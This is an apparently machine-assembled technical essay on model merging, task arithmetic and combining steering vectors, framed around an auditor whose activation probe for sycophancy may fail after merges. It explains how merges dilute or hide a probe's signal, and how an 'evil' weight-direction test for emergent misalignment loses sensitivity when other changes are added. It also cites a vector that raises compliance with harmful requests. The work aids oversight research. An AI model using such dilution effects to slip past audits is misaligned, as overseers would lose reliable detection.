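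### Why both results can be true

Suppose cross-task linearity holds perfectly and the company averages two models. The merged activation is then

½h_A + ½h_B = h₀ + ½δ_A + ½δ_B

The merged model's activation contains half of the flattery shift (δ_A) and half of the terseness shift (δ_B). It differs from the flattery-only model's activation by ½(δ_B − δ_A), so the merge has representation bias unless the two shifts are identical.

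For any number of changes with a shared coefficient α, the difference from model A is

h_merged − h_A = −(1 − α)δ_A + α(δ_B + δ_C + …) + ε

The term with δ_A is the missing part of A's own shift, and the bracketed terms are the shifts from other tasks. ε includes every departure from linearity, including any failure of a single shift to grow in proportion to its strength. Averaging eight models sets α to 1/8. Even with perfect linearity and weight disentanglement, where the other changes have no effect when the model processes A's inputs, the merged model would lack seven-eighths of A's shift.

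This would explain why weight averaging had the most bias, since task arithmetic can use a larger coefficient. A larger coefficient also adds more of the other shifts, and Yang and colleagues' results vary by task. Compared with weight averaging, task arithmetic raised accuracy on house numbers from 64% to 80% but lowered it on scenes from 65% to 55%, below the original model's 62%. They didn't measure how much of the bias came from each part of the formula, so ε may also be large.

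Under perfect linearity, a fixed probe's score in the averaged model is the average of its scores in the separate models. Suppose a prompt scores −5 in the original model and +5 in the flattery-only copy. The table shows three possible effects of terseness training.

| Model | Terseness has no effect | Terseness adds 2 | Terseness subtracts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Flattery only | +5 | +5 | +5 |
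| Terseness only | −5 | −3 | −7 |
| Weights averaged | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Both shifts added in full | +5 | +7 | +3 |

If the company adds both changes at full strength, the auditor gets the right answer in every column. If it averages them, flattery raises the score only to the threshold, so the auditor's answer depends on terseness.

She could move the threshold to −2.5, halfway between the original score and the one she expects in the merged model. The margin is then 2.5 instead of 5, but the disturbance from terseness has also halved, so it uses up the same share of the margin. The original model's variation between prompts doesn't shrink, though. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, about 16% of prompts now fall on the wrong side of the best threshold, compared with 2% before. Averaging over many prompts would reduce these errors. But she also needs to know the merging coefficient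 to place the threshold, which a company may not disclose.

CLIP's classifier is less sensitive to weakened shifts, because it only compares classes and a smaller lead is still a lead.

### Bias in language models that generate text

Zhou and colleagues left a full study of large language models to future work. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that most evaluations of merging methods used moderate-sized models such as BERT and T5. In *DARTS*, Sharma, Padala and Subramanian (2026) merged versions of Llama-2-7B specialised in code, mathematics and following instructions, then measured representation bias in the merged model.

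In the final layer, the bias was often two to three times as large at tokens 100 to 256 as in the first 50. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating along the text. These models process each token using only that token and earlier ones, so an early error can affect everything after it, and later tokens add errors of their own. The fine-tuning shifts themselves could also grow along the text. The bias would then grow even in a perfectly linear model, because half of a larger shift would be missing at later tokens. We can't tell which explanation is right from the growth in bias alone.

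The DARTS method changes Yang and colleagues' correction in two ways. It subtracts an additional fixed vector for each token position. During training, it also gives more weight to positions where the single-task model is uncertain about the next token, because a small error there is more likely to change which token the model writes.

The next table shows its effect on task-arithmetic merges. The scores are the percentages of programming problems solved, mathematics problems answered correctly, and replies that a judge preferred to those of GPT-3.5.

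| Coefficient | Skill | Bias removed (%) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Code | 8.2 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| 0.5 | Mathematics | 11.3 | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| 0.5 | Instructions | 42.9 | 49.5 | 58.6 |
| 0.7 | Code | 14.2 | 21.9 | 26.8 |
| 0.7 | Mathematics | 14.3 | 46.2 | 42.9 |
| 0.7 | Instructions | 51.0 | 49.3 | 59.2 |

Bias fell in every case, but with a coefficient of 0.7 the mathematics score also fell, by 3.3 points. The specialised mathematics model scored only 39.7, less than the uncorrected merge, so making the merged activations more like that model's may have removed something useful. This cannot fully explain the drop, because with a coefficient of 0.5 the merge also scored above 39.7 before correction and still improved.

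DARTS's advantage over Yang and colleagues' correction is smaller than the main comparison suggests. In that comparison, DARTS averaged 42.3 across the three skills and the older method averaged 37.6, but 37.6 was the older method's worst result in six runs. Over all six runs, DARTS averaged 42.6 and the older method 40.6. When the models were merged by averaging their weights, DARTS raised the average score only from 32.0 to 32.3.

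Correcting each position separately also contributed little. In the main run, this correction raised the average from 41.4 to 42.3 with the weighted training, and from 37.6 to 37.7 without it. Position may matter more to the auditor, because a threshold she sets on the first few tokens of a reply may be wrong two hundred tokens later. She should at least build and use her probe at the same positions. All of this evidence comes from one base model.

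### What a high cosine can hide

Neither the cosine similarity between whole activations nor the average distance between them shows how the activations differ along one probe's direction. Cosine similarity is especially insensitive to differences, because most of an activation may be common to all the models being compared.

In a simple example, activations have three parts: a common part of length 100, a part along the probe's direction w, and a part along a separate terseness direction. One fine-tuning run adds 10 along w, and the other adds 10 along the terseness direction. The probe subtracts 5 from the part along w.

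| Activation | Common | Along w | Terseness | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery only | 100 | 10 | 0 | +5 |
| Terseness only | 100 | 0 | 10 | −5 |
| Average of the two | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Actual merged model | 100 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The flattery signal has vanished in the merged model, yet the model's activation has a cosine of 0.999 and a length ratio of 0.998 with the average of the two single-change models' activations. Those two activations have a lower cosine with each other, 0.990, so the merged model would also pass the comparison that Zhou and colleagues used to rule out trivial matches.

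Comparing shifts instead of whole activations removes the part that the activations have in common. Here, the cosine between the actual merged shift and the expected one is only 0.71, which would reveal the problem. But if the terseness shift were five times as long, the cosine would be 0.98, and the problem would be easy to miss.

Combining token vectors before comparing them can also hide errors. Zhou and colleagues joined the vectors for all patches of an image into one long vector before computing the cosine, and in T5's encoder they averaged the vectors over tokens. CLIP's classifier uses a single summary vector, so an error confined to that vector might change the label while hardly affecting the cosine.

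Representation bias leaves a similar uncertainty. The corrected satellite-image activations still differed by 0.13 per entry on average, which across 512 entries gives an average distance of at least 0.13 × √512 ≈ 2.9. The output of a probe of length 1 might change by all of that distance or none of it, depending on the probe's direction.

To find out, the auditor needs the same prompt's score in three models:

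r(x) = s_merged(x) − ½s_A(x) − ½s_B(x)

The probe's offset cancels, so r is the departure from cross-task linearity along w. In the example, r is −5, which cancels the +5 expected from half of the flattery shift. She should compare the average and spread of r over many prompts with that expected contribution.

For a merge that adds task vectors, she should instead measure the interaction term along her probe, using copies of the model that each contain one change, scaled by the same coefficient as in the merge. If the interaction term is small but the score is still near the threshold, the cause is the coefficients or the direct effect of terseness, and she can calculate a new threshold from the single-change copies. If the term is large, she can't predict the merged model's score from those copies alone.

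Zhou and colleagues report similarities between whole activations, and Yang and colleagues report distances between them, but neither group reports this projection. The fine-tuned CLIP and T5 models that Zhou and colleagues used are public, so other researchers could measure the projection by training only the probe.

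## Interference as more changes are merged

The activation comparisons so far involved merges of two to eight models. Some developers merge a dozen, and the auditor needs to know how quickly her probe would become less reliable as more models are merged. Researchers first looked for the cause of failed merges in individual weights, where separately trained changes can conflict.

### Opposite signs and small entries

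*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of interference. Fine-tuning changes many weights that hardly matter for the task, so averaging dilutes a large, useful entry in one task vector with small, useless entries from the others. Two task vectors may also change the same weight in opposite directions, so averaging them leaves it close to its original value. Both happen in this invented example with four weights.

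| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 8 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Terseness | 1 | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain average | 4.5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| TIES | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| DARE, first draw | 8 | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| DARE, second draw | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

TIES merges task vectors in three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping its largest entries and setting the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues usually keep the top 20%, but the example keeps half, which leaves (8, 6, 0, 0) and (0, −4, 5, 0).
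2. Elect a sign for each weight by comparing the total of the positive entries with the total of the negative ones. For weight 2, the positive side wins by 6 to 4.
3. Average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign.

The developer then multiplies the result by a coefficient λ and adds it to the original weights. In the example, TIES keeps both of flattery's large entries but only one of terseness's. Which of terseness's entries survive therefore depends on the flattery training, so the company's weight change is no longer a sum of scaled task vectors.

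*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, which drops each entry of a fine-tuning change at random with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, so they double when p = ½. In the first draw above, the flattery change keeps its entries for weights 1 and 3, and the terseness change keeps its entries for weights 2 and 3. The second draw keeps the entries that the first dropped, so averaging the two draws gives the plain average.

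### What the repairs imply about the cause

If sign conflicts were the main problem, electing signs should be the most valuable step of TIES. Yadav and colleagues removed one step at a time and measured how far the merged model's score fell, both for T5-Base and for a three-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with a method that takes less compute.

| Change to TIES | Loss in T5-Base (points) | Loss in the 3B model (points) |
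|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| No sign election | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Zeros included in the average | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| λ fixed at 1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

The last two rows mostly concern the strength of the merged change, because including zeros in the average shrinks it and λ rescales it. Much of the damage that TIES repairs therefore comes from the weakening that any average causes, rather than from conflict between tasks.

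Signs do matter within a single task. Reversing the signs of the largest 20% or 30% of a task vector's entries ruined performance, while reversing the rest had little effect. Yadav and colleagues also ran TIES with signs taken from a model trained on all eleven tasks together. The merged model scored 72.0, compared with 66.4 when TIES elected the signs itself and 73.1 for the jointly trained model. But the jointly trained model had already learned to reconcile the tasks, so its signs contain information that the separate task vectors may lack. Sign conflicts also occur between models trained on the same task, so opposite signs don't necessarily reflect opposite functions.

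Yu and colleagues used DARE to drop 90% of the entries from a fine-tuned model's task vector without much loss, and up to 99% in a model with 70 billion weights. Suppose 10,000 weight changes each contribute 1 to some activation. After dropping 90% of them at random and multiplying the rest by ten, the total is still 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 300. If the contributions had random signs instead, their total would typically be about 100, and the same error of 300 would be three times as large as the total. The contributions that matter must therefore mostly push the activation in the same direction.

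It's less clear why DARE should reduce interference. If it improves a merge, the likely reason isn't that fewer entries overlap. DARE leaves every entry unchanged on average, so the first-order activation shift is also unchanged on average. The leading interaction, τ_AᵀMτ_B, multiplies entries of one task vector by entries of the other, and DARE drops entries from the two vectors independently, so the average of each product also stays the same. Only the terms that contain one task vector twice change systematically, because the average squared entry grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p), which is ten when p is 0.9.

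Yu and colleagues report that merging an instruction-following model with a code model improved on the code model by 19.57% on a programming benchmark. That comparison measures the instruction-following model's contribution and doesn't isolate the effect of dropping entries. *Souper-Model* (2025) found that TIES and DARE caused severe regressions in tool use, whereas plain averaging of carefully selected models was more stable.

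### Shared singular directions

Comparing weights one at a time also ignores how a layer uses them. Qiu, Wu and Yao (2025), in *Superpose Singular Features for Model Merging*, split each layer's weight change into simple parts with the singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how much of the direction v the layer's input contains, multiplies that by the strength σ and writes the result along the output direction u. Suppose flattery and terseness training each add one such part to a layer. When the input is v_A, the direction that flattery responds to, the merged layer's output along u_A is

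σ_A + σ_B (u_A · u_B)(v_A · v_B)

The second term is terseness's contribution. It is nonzero only if terseness both responds to flattery's input and writes along flattery's output direction. If flattery has strength 4, terseness has strength 3, their output directions are identical and their inputs overlap by 0.5, the result is 5.5 instead of 4. If terseness writes in the opposite direction, the result is 2.5.

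Qiu and colleagues solve a system of linear equations for multipliers that restore each part's original strength. In the first case, the multipliers are about 0.83 for flattery and 0.44 for terseness. This method treats interference as a predictable overlap that the developer can correct. But it protects only the output along u_A. An auditor's probe direction w usually isn't exactly u_A, so terseness can still change her score through its component along w.

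### Losses in merged language models

Yadav and colleagues merged different numbers of T5-Large models. With two tasks, TIES and task arithmetic kept nearly all of the single-task performance, while simple averaging lost about 10%. All three methods did worse as the number of tasks grew, and task arithmetic declined faster than TIES.

TIES hasn't kept this advantage in newer language models. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned several models separately on eight short language-understanding tasks, then merged the eight versions of each model. The table shows the average percentage of single-task accuracy that each merge lost.

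| Model | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 31.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.7 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 17.0 | 26.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19.0 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 31.9 |

TIES never beat averaging by more than half a point, and DARE was always the worst. In the 7B model, DARE scored 0% on two tasks with only two possible answers each. Guessing would give about 50%, so the merged model had probably stopped producing answers in a form the test could score. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this from a loss of the underlying skill, and a probe on the activations might still have predicted the right answers.

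Cao and colleagues also merged 25 random groups of eight public LoRA models built on Mistral-7B. In about two-thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its performance. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original models.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* seems to find the opposite, that task arithmetic improves as more models are merged. It merged between 2 and 12 public versions of each of four language models. But the study measured average scores on 16 general benchmarks, where the gain over the original model was mostly below 1%. A merged model can improve slightly on general benchmarks while losing much of what each version gained from fine-tuning. TIES stayed close to the original model's score, perhaps because the study used a coefficient of 0.1 for TIES and 1 for task arithmetic.

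Prediction error on text also falls as developers merge more models. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the improvement comes from the early merges and that further gains shrink roughly as 1/k, where k is the number of merged experts. This law describes overall error, so the auditor can't use it to determine how much of one particular change remains.

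Geometry suggests how the loss of a particular change might grow. Suppose n models have activations that are all the same distance Δ from one another on some input. The point closest to all of them is their average, and its distance from each is

Δ √((n − 1) / 2n)

This distortion is 0.5Δ for two models, 0.66Δ for eight and never more than 0.71Δ. Cao and colleagues prove a limit with the same maximum for all merges that behave like averages of the activations. The limit is best read as a worst case, since merging two models can cause less distortion. If averaging were the only problem, the first few models would cause most of the distortion. The limit doesn't cover merges that add task vectors at greater strength than averaging does, or the interaction terms, which can keep growing.

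### Size, similarity and strength of fine-tuning

When Cao and colleagues averaged the weights in Qwen models of three sizes, the larger models lost a greater share of their accuracy, but almost all of this trend came from one task. Accuracy on WNLI, a test of pronoun interpretation, fell by 48% in the 3B model, 75% in the 7B model and 85% in the 14B model. The average losses on the other seven tasks were similar across the three sizes, at 8.8%, 9.2% and 9.6%.

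Other measures favour larger models. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, the lowest error that merging can reach falls as the model grows, and Yu and colleagues could drop more entries from larger models. However, larger models have lower error after merging partly because they were better before it, and a model that tolerates dropped entries may not tolerate other changes.

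The choice of tasks seems to matter more than the merging method. In Cao and colleagues' statistical tests, the task had a highly significant effect on how much performance was lost, while the merging method did not. The averaged 14B model lost 2% on film-review sentiment but 30% on recognising duplicate questions. Similarity between tasks can help or hurt. Models trained to give the same answers may reinforce one another, while models trained to give different answers to similar text may interfere by changing the same activations.

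Stronger fine-tuning changes the weights more, which makes the first-order approximation less accurate. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually changed weights by less than 0.002. After further pretraining, the changes reached about 0.03 and DARE stopped working. DARE drops entries at random, and the resulting error grows in proportion to their size. This evidence concerns only DARE, not merging in general. None of these studies varied size, similarity and strength independently, so their separate effects remain uncertain.

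### Five personality traits in one model

Most of these merges combined tasks with separate inputs. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) studied a case closer to the auditor's, because a personality trait can affect almost any reply. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately for high and low levels of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They trained each of the ten models on 10,000 dialogues, then subtracted the original weights from each model's weights to get ten task vectors, which they call personality vectors.

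Sun and colleagues measured each trait by asking the models open-ended questions based on a 44-item personality questionnaire and having GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.92. When the researchers added one personality vector at strengths from 0.1 to 2, the trait score correlated with the strength at above 0.9.

They then merged five vectors at once, one for each trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The average correlation between intended strength and trait score was much lower.

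| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.575 | 0.548 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.646 | 0.613 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.313 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.608 |

The fall in correlation from 0.9 to 0.58 probably overstates the interference. In the five-trait merges, Sun and colleagues kept each trait's strength between 0.1 and 0.4, because higher totals made the model worse at following instructions. A narrower range of strengths lowers the correlation even if every trait responds as it did alone. A fair comparison would measure single traits over the same narrow range.

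Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker control to overlap between the vectors. The ten vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another because, they say, every model learned to express a personality through dialogue. Even the vectors for high and low levels of the same trait had positive similarity, although they should point in opposite directions if they contained only the trait.

A shared part can account for this. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared dialogue part c and a trait part t, with c perpendicular to every t. If the trait parts of two vectors are unrelated, a cosine of 0.3 means that c makes up 30% of each vector's squared length. If the trait parts are exact opposites, c must make up 65%. Adding five vectors makes the shared part five times as long, but unrelated trait parts become only √5 ≈ 2.2 times as long. A shared part that began at 30% would then make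 up 68% of the sum's squared length.

Subtraction gives more direct evidence of a shared effect. The original model scored 4.24 on openness. Subtracting the high-openness vector lowered this to 2.28, as expected, but subtracting the low-openness vector also lowered it, to 3.44. If the effects add, removing what the two vectors share lowered the score by about 1.4, and the part specific to the trait moved it by only 0.6 in either direction. Subtracting the low-trait vector lowered the scores for all five traits, although *Personality Vector* states that it raises them. Some answers also included disclaimers about being an AI without feelings, which suggests that subtraction had reduced the model's tendency to role-play a person.

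The improvement from DARE doesn't confirm that overlapping weights caused the weaker control, because on average DARE preserves what the changes have in common as well as everything else.

The auditor's probe may likewise respond partly to any dialogue training. If so, training for terseness on similar dialogues would raise the probe's score.

### Subtracting opposite fine-tunes

Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, remove the common part by training two models for opposite behaviours. One learns to be sycophantic, for example, and the other learns the reverse, from answers to similar questions. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives

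(θ₀ + c + t) − (θ₀ + c − t) = 2t

Subtracting one run's weights from the other's cancels the original weights and the common part, and doubles the trait part. The researchers call adding or subtracting this difference contrastive weight steering. Only what the two runs share cancels exactly, so if the sycophantic training answers are also longer, the difference will include length.

They produce the training answers by giving a model a system prompt that asks for the trait or its opposite, then leave that prompt out during fine-tuning. On sycophancy tests unlike the training questions, weight steering changed behaviour more than adding a direction to the activations did, especially the content of answers rather than their tone. It could also reduce sycophancy that a model had picked up during fine-tuning for another task, while preserving the gains on that task. This suggests the sycophancy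 direction keeps some of its effect when another change is present. However, the paper measures behaviour, so a probe's score could still have changed.

The same difference can also be used to test a model without prompts. Fierro and Roger built an "evil" weight direction from opposite fine-tunes and computed its cosine similarity with the weight changes from other training runs. With a few exceptions, runs that caused emergent misalignment had higher similarity than control runs. Fierro and Roger call this preliminary evidence that the method could reveal rare bad behaviour that never appears during testing.

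They also caution that the tasks were simple and controlled, that they compared against only one activation-steering method, and that a single unreliable number may be hard to act on. The test could also miss misalignment that comes from a model's reasoning while it answers rather than from a bad character learned in training.

Adding other changes would make the test less sensitive. Suppose a misalignment change alone has a cosine of 0.5 with the evil direction. If a company adds 49 perpendicular changes of the same length, the total is √50 ≈ 7 times as long and the cosine falls to about 0.07. That is still far above chance, but a harmless model might have the same cosine because its total change happens to share some component with the evil direction.

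The auditor could use the same contrast for her own probe. She would train one copy of the model to flatter and another to be blunt on similar dialogues, then fit the probe to tell the two copies apart. Any activation shift that both copies share would no longer help to separate them. She should still check the probe on the original model, because a boundary between flattery and bluntness may not be the right threshold for ordinary politeness.

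### Why perpendicular task vectors are not enough

If overlap between task vectors causes trouble, making them perpendicular should help. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merged accuracy rose as its method made LoRA changes more nearly perpendicular. *LoRI* (2025) argues that the expected interference between its nearly perpendicular changes is negligible, but only if the developer combines them correctly. Adding the two LoRA matrices separately and then multiplying gives

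(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two products are not part of either change. *LoRI* describes their effect as small but not negligible. Computing B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ separately and then adding them avoids this effect.

A near-zero cosine between two fine-tuning changes is weak evidence that they are unrelated. In a model with eight billion weights, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√(8 billion), or 0.00001. A measured value of 0.01 looks like zero on most plots but is about 900 times larger than expected by chance.

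That small overlap could also be the part that matters. Let g be the unit vector in weight space along which the probe's score changes fastest on some prompt. Suppose the task vectors for flattery and terseness each have length 1 and a component of 0.1 along g, and their remaining components are perpendicular to each other. Their cosine is only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but to first order both change the probe's score by the same amount, so the score can't be used to distinguish terseness from flattery. A high cosine can also be misleading, because even identical changes to one linear layer add exactly at its output.

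The inputs decide which parts of a change have any effect. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) writes the output of a merged layer on task 1's inputs as

W₁H₁ᵀ + B₂A₂H₁ᵀ

where W₁ is the layer after training on task 1 and each row of H₁ holds the layer's input for one example. The second term is the interference. It vanishes if A₂H₁ᵀ = 0, which depends on task 1's data and doesn't follow from perpendicular task vectors. The method therefore makes A₂H₁ᵀ as small as possible before training on task 2. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) derives conditions under which merged classifiers keep nearly all of their margin, and its orthogonality assumption likewise concerns the data.

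Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested strict orthogonality directly, although in an image generator. They trained a separate LoRA change for each of 30 visual concepts and merged every pair, producing 1,740 images with each method. Their method randomly assigns each output coordinate of a layer to at most one change, which makes the two contributions exactly orthogonal. As a control, they dropped coordinates at the same rate but allowed the changes to overlap.

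Five raters judged which image represented both concepts better. They preferred the perpendicular version to the control in 52.7% of comparisons, close to an even split, which suggests that making the outputs perpendicular did little to keep the concepts apart. Later layers mix the coordinates again, so separation in one layer may not survive to the final image. The raters preferred plain addition to the perpendicular version in 81.3% of comparisons, probably because dropping lowered image quality.

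Cao and colleagues found consistent evidence in language models. They compared merging losses with four measures of conflict between weights, including the share of opposite signs and the cosine between task vectors. All four correlated minimally with the losses, whereas incompatibility between the models' activations correlated strongly. The auditor would therefore learn more from measuring the terseness shift along w than from comparing the two task vectors.

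## Adding steering vectors together

Training a copy of a model for every behaviour is slow, so the auditor might look for a faster way to test how behaviours combine. She could compute one steering vector for flattery and another for terseness, each from a few hundred prompts, and add both to the model's activations as it runs. Researchers have tried this with pairs and triples of behaviours, and their results range from almost exact addition to complete failure.

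### Where the sum is exact

Let v_F and v_T be the vectors for flattery and terseness, and s_F and s_T the strengths the auditor chooses for them. Adding both at layer ℓ gives

h̃_ℓ = h_ℓ + s_F v_F + s_T v_T

If the text is the same in every run, adding steering vectors at layer ℓ doesn't change what the layers up to ℓ compute. The joint shift at layer ℓ therefore equals the sum of the separate shifts, and the interaction term there is zero for every probe. The text has to stay the same because a steered model writes different words, so its later activations come from a different text.

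She could also inject each vector at its own layer, for example terseness at layer 6 and flattery at layer 14. The layers in between may distort the terseness vector, but they can't mix it with the flattery vector, which hasn't been added yet. At layer 14 the total shift is exactly the flattery vector plus the shift that the terseness vector has produced by then, so the two can interact only in later layers.

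Steering two behaviours at once can go wrong in two ways. The vectors may overlap, so that each pushes the model partly in the other's direction. The later layers may also respond to the sum differently than to each vector alone. Normalisation is enough to cause this second problem, because adding a second vector usually makes the activation longer, and rescaling then shrinks the first vector's contribution.

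### Giving each vector its own settings

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues summed vectors for several safety-related behaviours into one, but the combined vector largely failed to produce the behaviours together. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues recount that result in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) and ask whether such failures come from poorly chosen layers and strengths rather than from addition itself.

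They tested instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion. One vector made the model answer English prompts in another language, one made it concise, and one raised its compliance with harmful requests. They first tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths, then combined the vectors using the settings that had worked best or nearly best, without further tuning.

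Each test used 70 prompts and combined several scores between 0 and 1:

- Language: the share of replies that a classifier assigns to the target language with more than 95% probability.
- Conciseness: the fraction by which the steered replies are shorter than the reference replies.
- Compliance: a safety classifier's rating of the reply.
- Relevance: another model's judgement of whether the reply is coherent and answers the question.

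Kang and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the scores, which is low if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

Each of the three vectors worked alone, but only with suitable settings. For example, language steering at the last layer tested scored close to zero in every model, at any vector strength tested. Kang and colleagues plot their scores but don't list the numbers. They compare the combined vectors with written instructions that ask for the same behaviours.

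| Combined vectors | Average score compared with instructions | Variation between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Language and compliance | Higher in all four models | Widest in the smaller Llama |
| Language and conciseness | Generally lower | Larger than for language and compliance |
| All three | Higher in all four models | Largest |

Models often refuse harmful requests even when the prompt tells them to comply, whereas a short answer in German is easy to get by asking. The second combination therefore had to beat a more effective instruction than the first and third did, so the results don't necessarily mean that language combines well with compliance and badly with conciseness.

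The combination of all three vectors included an ordinary sum at a single layer, because language had its own layer but the other two vectors shared one in every model. The combination's conciseness score compared every model's replies with those of one steered Llama model, which favours models that write less even without steering.

A high score doesn't guarantee a good reply, either. In one example that Kang and colleagues list as a success, the model answers a question about vaccination and herd immunity with a few words of ungrammatical German that don't mention herd immunity.

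### Does a low cosine predict success?

The cosine similarities between the three kinds of vector were close to zero at every depth. The main exception was a slight positive similarity between language and conciseness in later layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well, and they found some support for this when combining language and compliance vectors. In the larger Qwen model, adding the compliance vector to language steering lowered the score only for German and Russian, whose vectors were the most similar to the compliance vector in late layers.

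They call this support preliminary. The evidence covers only three pairs of behaviours, and the weaker pair also faced the stronger instructions. The similarity between language and conciseness was higher for languages that the model splits into more tokens, so it may partly reflect text length.

The cosines also compare vectors from the same layer, but the experiment added the language vector at an earlier layer than the other two. The layers in between transform the language vector before the second vector is added. The auditor could measure the relevant overlap by steering with the language vector alone, recording the shift in activations at the layer where the second vector is added, and comparing that shift with the second vector.

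### Adding personality vectors at one layer

Steering vectors can sometimes be added together at a single layer. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, did this with personality vectors and got results close to perfect addition. They extracted ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of the same five traits that Sun and colleagues merged as task vectors. Each vector contrasts replies written under prompts that encourage the trait with those written under prompts that discourage it. GPT-4.1-mini graded the steered replies from 0 to 100.

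One test combined the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous" at strength 1. It also measured carelessness, because the nervous and careless vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.60. In the table, the row of sums shows the unsteered score plus the effect of each vector on its own.

| Steering | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive vector | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
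| Nervous vector | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Sum of separate effects | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Both vectors | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The side effect on carelessness matches the prediction exactly, and the two intended traits fall 0.3 and 0.6 points short of their predictions. Feng and colleagues give no error bars for this test, but their 95% confidence intervals in a related experiment were ±0.9 to ±1.6 points. The small shortfalls therefore mean little, and the exact match is partly luck.

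This was also an easy test, because each intended trait depended almost entirely on one vector. Adding the nervous vector to itself is a harder test. At strength 1, it raises the nervousness score by 32.6 points, so two copies would bring the score to 78.2 if the effect were linear. Feng and colleagues measured 96.8 at strength 2. The shift at the injection layer exactly doubles, so the extra 18.6 points must come from the later layers, the choice of words or the grading scale.

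They offer a second experiment as evidence that traits are independent. They held the "outgoing" vector at strength 1, varied the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2, and repeated this at five neighbouring layers. The outgoing score never moved by more than 1.2 points. But they don't compare these results with their earlier test of the compassionate vector alone, and that comparison suggests a large interaction.

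| Strength of compassionate vector | Compassion score without outgoing vector | Compassion score with outgoing vector |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 98.4 |

Subtracting the compassionate vector lowers the score by 19 points on its own but by only 5.7 when the outgoing vector is present. If the two effects simply added, the combined score would be 72.0, which is 13.3 points below the measured score. The two columns come from separate experiments, so a difference in procedure could explain the gap. But the columns agree closely at strengths 0 and 1, so a general difference in grading is unlikely.

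Feng and colleagues also built a system that chooses strengths for up to five traits before each reply and adds all the vectors at one layer. A language-model judge preferred its replies to the unsteered model's in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. Such sums can therefore be useful, but these comparisons don't show whether each vector kept the effect it had alone.

### When added vectors fail completely

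In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) had almost no success adding steering vectors together. They asked Qwen3-8B to meet two or three exact requirements at once, such as replying in Spanish, in 50 to 70 words, or entirely in lower case. A reply counted as a success only if it met all of them.

In their own method, they train an artificial word for each requirement, so that the frozen model responds to it as it would to a written instruction. This doesn't add anything to the activations inside the network. They then train another artificial word, meaning "and", to go between any two of the others. In the table, familiar combinations contain only requirements from the "and" word's training, and new combinations contain at least one that wasn't in it.

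| Method | Familiar pairs (%) | New pairs (%) | Familiar triples (%) | New triples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Merged LoRA changes | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Artificial words side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Artificial words with learned "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |

Written instructions, which involve no training on pairs, also did worse on the new combinations, so those combinations must be harder in themselves. The learned "and" helped by making the order of the artificial words matter less. Swapping two words changed accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points without it, compared with 5 points when it stood between them.

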